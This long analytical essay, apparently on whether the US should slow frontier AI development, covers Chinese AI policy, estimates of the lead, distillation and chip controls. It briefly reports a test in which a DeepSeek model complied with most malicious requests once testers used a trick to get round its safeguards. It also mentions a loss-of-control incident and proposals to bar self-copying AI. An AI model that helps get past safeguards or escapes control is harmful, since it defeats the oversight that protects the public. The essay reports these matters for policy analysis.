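| Feared harm | Anthropic's evidence or reasoning | Does China have to be ahead? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated repression | Police in Xinjiang already use facial recognition, biometric records and mass surveillance. AI could replace the human enforcers on whom authoritarian rule has always depended. | No |
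| Repression in other countries | China exports surveillance technology that helps other autocrats stifle dissent. | No |
| Military advantage | The Chinese army is buying AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It could field a new capability within weeks. | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Claude Mythos Preview can find software flaws and combine them into an attack. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had the first use of it. | Yes |
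| Careless development | By 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results of safety evaluations. | No, a close second place is enough |

Repression inside China is the best documented of these harms, but an American lead would do little to prevent it, because a government can watch its citizens with a year-old model. An American slowdown would hardly change what the Chinese police can do, unless it allowed China to develop much better models than it otherwise would.

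The case is stronger for cyberattacks, where a few months can matter a great deal. Using Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. An attacker who had such a model first could have used those bugs before they were fixed. This gives the United States a good reason to avoid falling behind, but it doesn't justify going as fast as possible, because a country that gives up only part of its lead still gets each new capability first.

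As evidence of carelessness, Anthropic cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. R1-0528 dates from May 2025, but Anthropic reports a similar pattern in a newer model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. These results concern misuse, and they are particularly worrying for open-weight models because any user can remove their safeguards. They are less informative about loss of control. The worst known loss-of-control incident happened at OpenAI, although this may be partly because American models are more capable and American companies publish more about their failures.

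In its paper, Anthropic predicts a continuing contest with China and warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests that one side will win conclusively. Anthropic also thinks that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed while the United States has a large lead. Roussel and colleagues' model suggests the opposite, because a country that is far behind has more reason to take risks. The leading country has more to offer in a bargain, such as chips, but only if it is willing to give some of them up.

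### Plans and money

China wants to be a leader in AI, and in 2017 its State Council set a goal of world leadership by 2030. Its more recent plans are mostly about using AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, boost the economy and deal with the country's demographic problems. The five-year plan released in March 2026 has only a cautious line about exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence".

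China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. These technologies changed the world, but no country gained a lasting monopoly by having them first. A government that saw AI as a decisive weapon would probably concentrate its scarce chips in one national project, but Transformer reports no concerted move by China to do this.

China is spending a lot on AI, but less than the United States. Anthropic puts Beijing's investment in AI and semiconductors at tens of billions of dollars. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement that it intends to provide a trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) for AI over five years. American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres. Zhipu AI, one of the best-known Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion in total,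 including from its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

Comparing the Chinese government's plans with the ambitions of American companies is misleading, because the American government has not clearly committed itself to building superintelligence either. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales to China, which would be odd if it were racing for world domination. The two countries' companies are more alike. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI.

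Chinese companies' lower spending is also poor evidence of what they want to do, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, also thinks spreading AI through the economy suits China's strengths better. If chips became plentiful, these companies might well spend much more on frontier AI.

In September 2026 Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that American AI developers can see risks that Chinese developers cannot, because the Americans have far more computing power. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they feel the risks too, while balancing development against risk. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab agreed with the premise, saying that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*).

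Xu's conclusion doesn't follow from this premise. Developers can learn about a danger from someone else's accident, and the Hugging Face break-in is public knowledge. Huawei also makes AI chips, so it would profit if Chinese developers sped up. But if Xu is right that these developers haven't seen the danger themselves, American companies could do more to encourage a slowdown by showing them detailed evidence than by urging them to worry.

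### Human control in Chinese policy and science

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for innovation and openness in AI, and for stronger awareness of risk to ensure that AI is "secure and controllable". He also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes. The day before, representatives of 29 countries had signed an agreement founding a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The official summary of Xi's speech, in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026), includes no limit on how capable AI may become or how fast it may advance.

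Chinese officials also use "secure and controllable" for technology that foreigners cannot cut off, so the phrase does not necessarily mean that humans can shut a system down. Some other official statements are clearer. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee issued a safety framework that lists preventing loss of control as one of its principles. More recently, the head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

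Beijing has also shown that it will restrain its own companies. It has separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. Under the 2023 generative AI rules, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. But these rules do not apply to models that a company uses only internally, so they do not cover the automated AI research that most worries Amodei and Pachocki. China has no comprehensive AI law yet, though the government confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one.

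Some of China's leading scientists go much further. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety together with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The participants' joint statement, which appears in English and Chinese in Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), warns that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. Yao and Zhang signed it, as did Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. They recommended:

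- mandatory registration of models above a certain level of capability;
- independent audits of the developers of frontier models;
- red lines that, if a system crossed them, would require the immediate shutdown of that system and all its copies; and
- proof, to a regulator's satisfaction, that the most advanced systems will not cross those lines, both during training and before release.

The last of these could slow development considerably, because a developer who could not provide the proof would have to stop training. At a later meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

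These scientists do not speak for the government, and Chinese companies have not adopted their proposals. But they have signed a warning about human extinction in Chinese as well as English, so Americans would be wrong to assume that nobody in China worries about it.

### How China received Amodei's essay

In the essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei called for pacing and, eventually, coordination with China. Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and called for a crackdown on smuggling, remote use of foreign data centres, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. A Chinese lead, Amodei wrote, "would pose grave danger" to the world. Coordinated pacing appealed to Amodei partly because it would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

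To a Chinese official, this meant that China should slow down, make do with fewer chips and stay in second place. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked, if the United States wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, responded on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, and that everyone should promote its open and inclusive development. Forlini's *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) treated this as a rejection of a slowdown. But according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), Guo was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security. The published reply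 neither accepted nor rejected a limit on the pace of development. Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, had taken a similar position in June, before the essay appeared. Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) quotes Mao's view that AI does not belong only to major countries and should not become an arena of confrontation.

(Some reports add an angrier reply from the commerce ministry. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, wrote that the ministry called the essay further proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony". This may confuse two disputes. In China's Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), published three days before the essay, the ministry was answering American accusations about distillation.)

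State media were much more hostile than the foreign ministry. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions for containing China. The telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang told the paper that Amodei accepts that pacing will need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, thought the leading companies wanted to turn a short-lived technical advantage into permanent barriers for everyone else. The Global Times noted that the essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plans for a stock-market listing, which might value the company at about $2 trillion.

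Xiang has a good point about the essay's terms. The attack on the companies' motives is less convincing, even though they would benefit from rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Qi that no company would slow down, but OpenAI had already paused some of its training that summer. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and Altman said OpenAI had slowed down too, "at a real competitive cost". These delays are short and nobody in Beijing can check them, but Ma's prediction seems to have been wrong.

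Even hostile commentary sometimes accepts that the danger is real. *美三巨頭齊喊AI刹車，是真怕出事還是怕別人上車？* ("Three American giants call for the brakes on AI. Are they really afraid of an accident, or of other people getting on board?"), a 2026 article from the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, concludes that their motives are about half and half. It cites Zhu Youping of China's State Information Center, who sees a shift from models that talk to agents that act on their own, and thinks that occasional accidents could become frequent and systemic. Zhu also warns that safety standards can become a barrier to entry. The article recommends outside regulation combined with open-source models that anyone can inspect.

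### The forum in Hong Kong

The clearest rejection of a slowdown came from government advisers and scholars at a governance forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, two days after Amodei and Altman published new essays on the pace of AI. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said, "Development is paramount." *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao opposed restricting development over "one concern or another".

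Gao did make an exception, saying that restrictions should apply to systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. The exception could be a very large one, because people who want to pace frontier development are mainly worried about recursive self-improvement. If Gao's category includes systems that build their successors, then Gao and Amodei disagree less about what to restrict than it seems from their public statements. If it covers only systems that have already gone beyond their design limits, Gao's restrictions would come too late to help.

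Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, gave a reason to prefer the broader reading by warning that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they set for it.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to determine the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with vested interests. Gong recommended civil aviation as a model because it combines strict safety rules with innovation, and called for mandatory reporting of incidents. But aviation regulators also ground unsafe planes. China's regulator was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its second fatal crash, in March 2019, and American airlines could not fly the plane again for about 20 months. Using aviation as a model for AI regulation therefore means accepting that the authorities may halt a dangerous product until its maker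 fixes it.

The panellists also saw room for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. Kanchwala reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Gong wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report to each other, so that the notification system announced after their September summit could start working.

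### How far the race is an American story

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson argue that there is no AI race to win, because AI has no finish line like the Moon landing that ended the space race. Knowledge also leaks, so a leader who speeds up tends to speed up its rivals too. For example, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it revealed little about how the model worked, but the release showed competitors that the approach succeeded. DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

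Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technologies spread slowly between countries. A few countries have kept their advantage in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines for decades. They also recognise that self-improving AI could turn a small lead into a large one, but they doubt it will, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. This doubt is the weakest part of their case, since even a few months of very rapid progress might be enough for a decisive attack.

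Arbel and Tokson's other main argument is that talk of a race can cause one. Transformer gives a small example from the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, held just after the American government released an AI plan that began by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant complained that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and three colleagues have studied who tells the story of the race. Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". One of the colleagues wrote the Transformer article, which draws on their joint research and describes how companies have used the story:

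- In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official decided that this was just a sales pitch.
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors.
- In 2024 opponents of a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".
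- In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the government's AI plan, and used it to support every policy it proposed, including looser copyright rules.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) shows that Anthropic and Google, like OpenAI, appealed to international competition in their advice on the same plan. Companies also cite competition with China to support opposite policies. Anthropic thinks the United States will stay ahead by withholding its chips from China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, thinks the country will win by selling them there.

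This is good evidence that the China argument is useful to lobbyists, and a reason to check it carefully, but it isn't evidence that the argument is false. Democratic and Republican officials have embraced it, some sincerely, and a company can profit from repeating a true claim.

The behaviour of Chinese companies partly supports the claim that China is trying to reach the frontier of AI. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in order to copy its abilities through distillation. The Chinese government calls American complaints about distillation groundless and says that many AI companies use the technique. But companies that copy a leading model on this scale are clearly trying to reach the frontier. According to a JPMorgan analysis, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close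 to it in the summer of 2026.

There is much less public evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence in order to dominate the world. Moonshot and Z.ai released those two models as open weights. A government that thought it was building a decisive weapon would probably not let its companies give away models so close to the best in the world. Open release also attracts customers and spreads Chinese technology, so it fits ordinary commercial rivalry much better than an arms race. A secret state project remains possible, though it would have to compete for the same scarce chips.

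China would probably not join a unilateral American pause. Chinese companies have customers, investors and competitors, and their government wants AI to support the economy. That is enough reason to carry on if American companies stopped, even if nobody in Beijing has thought about superintelligence. Disproving the race story would therefore not answer Bessent, although its critics sometimes write as if it would.

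The critics' evidence matters more for an agreement. A government that mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals could accept a joint limit on the most dangerous frontier research and still get most of what it wants, while one that wanted world domination through superintelligence would have to give up its main goal.

### What a refusal can show

Chinese critics of Amodei's essay were responding to the head of a company, not to an offer from the American government. The American president had rejected the essay's main idea too. "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress," Trump told an audience by telephone, according to Forlini. Washington would have given China nothing in return for a promise to slow down.

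The essay's terms also make it easy to see why China might refuse them. In the previous section's stag hunt, mutual restraint was worth 0.8 to each side and racing alone only 0.7. If an agreement locked in the current ranking and China valued a secure second place at only 0.5, China would do better by racing, even if it agreed with Amodei about the danger and trusted the Americans to hold back.

China's refusal of Amodei's package is only weak evidence about whether it would accept an equal limit. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that it would. A China willing to accept an equal limit would probably still have refused the package, say 95% of the time, and an unwilling China would always have refused. By Bayes' rule, the refusal lowers the chance that China is willing only to about 49%.

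The remarks in Hong Kong are better evidence, because Gao opposed slowing down on any terms. Suppose Chinese advisers would talk like that 60% of the time if China were willing, and 95% of the time if it were not. The chance that China is willing then falls again, to 37.5%. Gao does not decide Chinese policy, and these figures are invented, but they illustrate why a general objection to slowing down should count for much more than an objection to being contained.

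Beijing's silence is also some evidence. Guo could have replied that China would pace its development if Washington lifted the chip controls. That offer would have had little downside for China and put Washington in an awkward position. Paul Triolo, an adviser on technology policy, told Forlini that Xi wants a "serious dialogue" on the safety of frontier models, but wanting a dialogue is very different from accepting a limit.

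An offer on equal terms would be a better test, although the two countries might not agree on what "equal" means. Amodei wants a speed limit, which would let both countries improve their models by the same amount each year and so preserve the American lead. A ceiling on capability would also apply the same rule to both, but it would stop the Americans first and allow the Chinese to catch up. China therefore has reason to prefer a ceiling, and the United States a speed limit. Washington has never offered a ceiling, so nobody knows whether Beijing would accept one.

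## How far one country could slow down alone

The United States could slow down without any agreement for as long as its lead lasts. People call this "spending the lead." A country nine months ahead can use some of those months for safety work and still reach each new level of capability first. This does not require trusting China, but it does require a lead long enough to be useful and a fair idea of its length.

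### How large the lead is

Estimates published in 2026 run from a couple of weeks to almost a year, mostly because people measure different things.

The longest record comes from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index, the ECI. The method assumes that a model of capability C will score

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope a. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope measures how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch fits all these values at once, so it can compare two models that took different tests. By this measure, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14.

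In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated from its own tests that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier. It used nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of the benchmarks were not public, so developers could not have trained their models on those questions.

Then on 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had upset the usual estimates that the US led by six to 12 months. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who concluded that China had caught up.

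Moonshot's own results looked impressive. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, and beat the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that the 35 included no cybersecurity or biology tests and no serious mathematics. Using the ECI instead, scaling01 estimated two different gaps:

- The backward-looking gap is the time since American models had the ability that the best Chinese model has now. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months.
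- The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese models need to match the best American one. On scaling01's central estimates, Moonshot and Z.ai would match Claude Mythos Preview in late December 2026, 8.6 to 8.8 months after its April release.

A country that wants to use its lead to slow down needs to know how long its rival will take to catch up. This is harder to estimate than how far behind the rival is now, because it requires a forecast.

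| Source | What it measures | Gap in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | ECI, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks, DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | About 8 |
| scaling01 | ECI, Kimi K3, looking backward | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | ECI, Moonshot and Z.ai, looking forward to Mythos Preview | 8.6 to 8.8 |
| scaling01 | An index weighted towards short coding and agent tasks, looking backward | 1.2 to 1.6 |

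Other estimates depend more on judgement. *On Kimi K3* (thezvi) puts Kimi K3 at least four months behind, with a best guess of six. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates a gap of two to three months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the gap could grow to as much as nine months.

Some widely quoted figures for the AI gap between the US and China are percentages. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) cites a Stanford finding that the best American model led by 2.7% in March. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence for its June figure, and the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. These percentages don't measure how long China needs to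 catch up, and some aren't meaningful. On the ECI, Fable 5 scores 163 and Kimi K3 scores 158, a gap of 3%, but the index has no natural zero, and subtracting 100 from every score would turn the same gap into 8%.

### Why public models can mislead

Comparing public models can understate the American lead. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public got nothing comparable until Fable 5 in June, so such a comparison missed about three and a half months. American companies also spend longer than Chinese ones on safety testing before release, which scaling01 thinks could add another month to the gap. thezvi suspects that Kimi K3, which Moonshot tested at maximum effort, does better on benchmarks than in practical work.

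The same comparison can overstate the lead if Chinese companies are holding models back too. Anthropic wrote in May that they seemed to be moving away from open release and keeping their best models proprietary. Nobody outside those companies knows how good their unreleased models are.

The gap also varies by field. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 came first at building web pages but did badly on very hard mathematics. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI found in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it was significantly worse than the latest frontier models at cyber tasks such as developing exploits, so the United States had a longer lead in cyberattacks than the averages suggest. But Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI experiments run faster, so the lead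 in automated AI research may be shorter than average.

### Spending nine months

Suppose the lead is nine months, near the top of the recent estimates. If the leader slows to a fraction r of its former pace and the follower keeps going as before, the follower catches up after

9 / (1 − r)

months. A leader that stops completely has nine months. At half speed it has 18, and at three-quarters speed it has 36. But the total delay is the same in all three cases, because 18 months at half speed also leaves the leader nine months behind where it would have been. A leader that wants to keep a reserve of three months can delay by only six.

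A nine-month delay would be worthwhile. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10%, as in the earlier examples. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the risk falls to about 9.2% over the nine months. If research halves it each year, the risk falls to 5.9%. Under the break-even rule, a delay this long needs to lower the risk by only 0.28 percentage points.

However, a leader that uses its whole lead to slow down will reach the dangerous level of capability at the same time as a follower that may have done no safety work. The two would then be in the kind of close race in which the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model drop their precautions. It is therefore valuable for the leader to keep part of its lead in reserve and to publish safety research that the follower can use.

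Many safety measures barely reduce the lead over China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of safety concerns on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". That is a good answer to people who oppose ordinary testing requirements because of China, but it doesn't apply to a deliberate slowdown of many months.

### How Chinese progress depends on American models

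The calculation changes if the follower gets some of its progress from the leader. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* that what matters is the gap that would exist if the United States slowed down. They separate what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what those companies get from America through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other means.

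Distillation involves training a model on a stronger model's answers, and can include using the stronger model to grade its work. Anthropic bars Chinese companies from using Claude, so those that use it have to disguise themselves. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by an American think tank, describes "transfer stations", intermediaries that pass on requests and hide where they came from. Anthropic attributes more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of the model's release.

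Followers also learn from releases without copying outputs, as DeepSeek's quick response to OpenAI's o1 suggests. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists replicating the leaders' innovations as one of three main ways for laboratories with few chips to keep up, along with using the leaders' models and improving algorithms and data faster than the leaders do.

It is hard to say how much of China's progress comes from these sources. Since about autumn 2025, Chinese companies' scores on scaling01's coding-heavy index have risen faster than American companies' scores, even though the Chinese companies have fewer chips. Distillation could explain this, but so could the fact that catching up is easier than leading. SCSP warns that benchmark data cannot show whether gains come from copying or from Chinese engineering. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests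 that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks, presumably because American models often refuse such requests and so provide few examples to copy.

*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers are also building products on Chinese open models. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* notes that DeepSeek's founder deliberately recruited researchers trained in China. An American slowdown would not stop those researchers from coming up with new ideas.

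Suppose half of the follower's progress comes from the leader's models. If the follower depends on the leader's latest advances, that half slows when the leader does. The lead then lasts 9 / (0.5 × (1 − r)) months, twice as long as it would if the follower progressed independently.

But a follower that is nine months behind can also copy things the leader published long ago. It has a lot to copy while it is far behind, and less as it gets closer. If its pace is 0.5 plus one-eighteenth of the gap in months, the gap stays at nine months while the leader runs at full speed. When the leader slows, the results are:

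| Leader's pace | Follower keeps its pace | Half its progress follows the leader's latest advances | Half its progress comes from copying what it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full stop | Caught in 9 months | Caught in 18 months | Caught in 12.5 months |
| Half speed | Caught in 18 months | Caught in 36 months | Never caught, but the gap halves every 12.5 months |
| Three-quarters speed | Caught in 36 months | Caught in 72 months | Never caught; the gap settles at 4.5 months |

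The last column seems the most realistic, since old models remain available to copy. It strongly favours pacing over a pause. Over four years, a leader at three-quarters speed would gain a year for safety work and still be 4.5 months ahead.

Blocking distillation would help further. A follower limited to the half of its progress that it makes itself could never catch a leader moving at half speed, and would need 18 months to catch one that had stopped. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a great deal and is relatively easy to fix. Withholding models would also give the follower less to copy, but Jeremy Howard pointed out that it would not slow a leader that used the models for its own research.

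### What chip controls do to the gap

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Chinese companies have partly made up for the shortfall by smuggling in chips. American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

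Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. They could do this because the export rules covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply these companies with significant computing power, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses remote access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

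If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot's pace would halve, and a gap that would have taken nine months to close would take 18. That would fit Anthropic's prediction in May that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. But the rule is only weeks old, Moonshot assumed a complete loss of access in its forecast, and the United States has to stay ahead of whichever Chinese company is fastest. If Alibaba or DeepSeek has a better supply of chips, slowing Moonshot will not add much to the lead.

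### Slowing down without Beijing

These arguments suggest that American laboratories could slow down together before China agreed to anything. In the second step of Amodei's plan for pacing, companies in democratic countries would do this by agreeing on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The blogger mtslive, in *America First*, thinks unilateral action might be nearly as effective as a global agreement, and much faster, if Chinese progress depends heavily on American models. mtslive admits this is speculation and wants someone to measure how much of each foreign release comes from American capabilities.

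Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has come to a similar view. He wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with him. One option is to limit research to 20% of a company's computing power and reserve the rest for serving customers.

The lead might be much shorter than the government thinks. If officials plan for a nine-month lead but it is really four months, developing at half speed would use it up in eight months instead of 18. They could reduce this risk by testing Chinese models as they appear and speeding up again if the gap falls below some minimum. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 within days of its launch, so this is practical for released models, but it would not detect a secret one.

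American companies are also racing each other. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol a month after Anthropic released Fable 5. The United States has a nine-month lead over China in the example, but any one company has a lead of perhaps a few weeks over its American rivals, so the companies have to slow down together.

Antitrust law makes it difficult for rival AI companies to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and a promise to improve their products more slowly could easily count as one. In 1969 the Justice Department sued America's big carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution-control technology. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, and said that such arguments belonged before Congress.

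Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private deal among laboratories to slow down, but it hardly obstructs a slowdown that the government wants. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Companies can still slow down independently, and they can lobby together for a law that slows them all. Congress could impose a limit or grant an antitrust exemption, and the Defense Production Act already gives some antitrust protection to voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence.

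Theft may be the most serious objection. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can be copied like any other file, and a rival that steals them gains the leader's capability at once. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends a scenario in which China stays three to six months behind through 2028 and tries to catch up by stealing weights and algorithmic secrets. In that scenario, China never fully closes the gap because it still has fewer chips for running the stolen model and training its successor.

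A slowdown makes theft more tempting because a stolen model stays at the frontier for longer. If the chance of a successful theft were 3% a month, the chance of at least one would be 24% over nine months and 42% over 18. Developers should therefore spend the first part of a slowdown on security, to make the rest of their lead last longer.

### Do chip controls buy time or prevent an agreement?

Supporters of chip controls think the controls create a lead that a careful country could use to slow down. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) found that the controls had slowed China substantially despite poor enforcement. It also explained that China still produces competitive models because controls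 can limit a whole industry's computing power more easily than stop one well-resourced training run.

The Asia Society doubts that denying China chips preserves a lead, because the gap, once estimated at 12 to 14 months, shrank while the controls were in force. That doesn't show the controls failed, since the gap might have closed sooner without them and Chinese companies were getting around them. CEPA objects that China will reach advanced AI anyway, probably within a few years, but a temporary delay is enough for someone who wants an extra year or two for safety research.

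A stronger criticism is that the United States has mostly not used the time it gained from the controls to slow down. It has had a lead throughout the period of the controls, but its companies have used nearly all of it to build better models faster. The delay of at least six weeks that Amodei disclosed in November is about a sixth of a nine-month lead. Controls help safety only if someone then slows down, and many of their supporters want them so that America can win.

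Controls may also make an agreement harder to reach, because Beijing regards them as containment. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that they block any international safety regime, since none can work without China, and that they raise the risk of conflict over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. If China thought that American companies were about to reach AGI with Taiwanese chips, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise consider.

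In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says the chip export controls have probably made cooperation less likely, because smuggling could leave even the Chinese government unsure where all its chips are. Even if China did not resent the controls and sincerely wanted an agreement, it could be unable to prove that it had no secret project. Roughly, Kokotajlo would either repeal the controls or enforce them.

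The November rule could make this problem better or worse. Rented chips sit in known data centres, whose owners can record who uses them and for how long. If Chinese companies that lose access to these chips use fewer chips overall, the lead grows. If they buy smuggled chips instead, the United States will find their computing power harder to monitor, and perhaps nobody will be able to count the chips.

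## Agreed limits on human genetic engineering and whether they held

People who believe rivals can show restraint together often cite human genetic engineering as an example. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month AI pause listed human cloning and changes to the human germline (eggs, sperm and embryos, whose DNA passes to descendants) among the technologies that society had already paused. Others cite the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different organisms).

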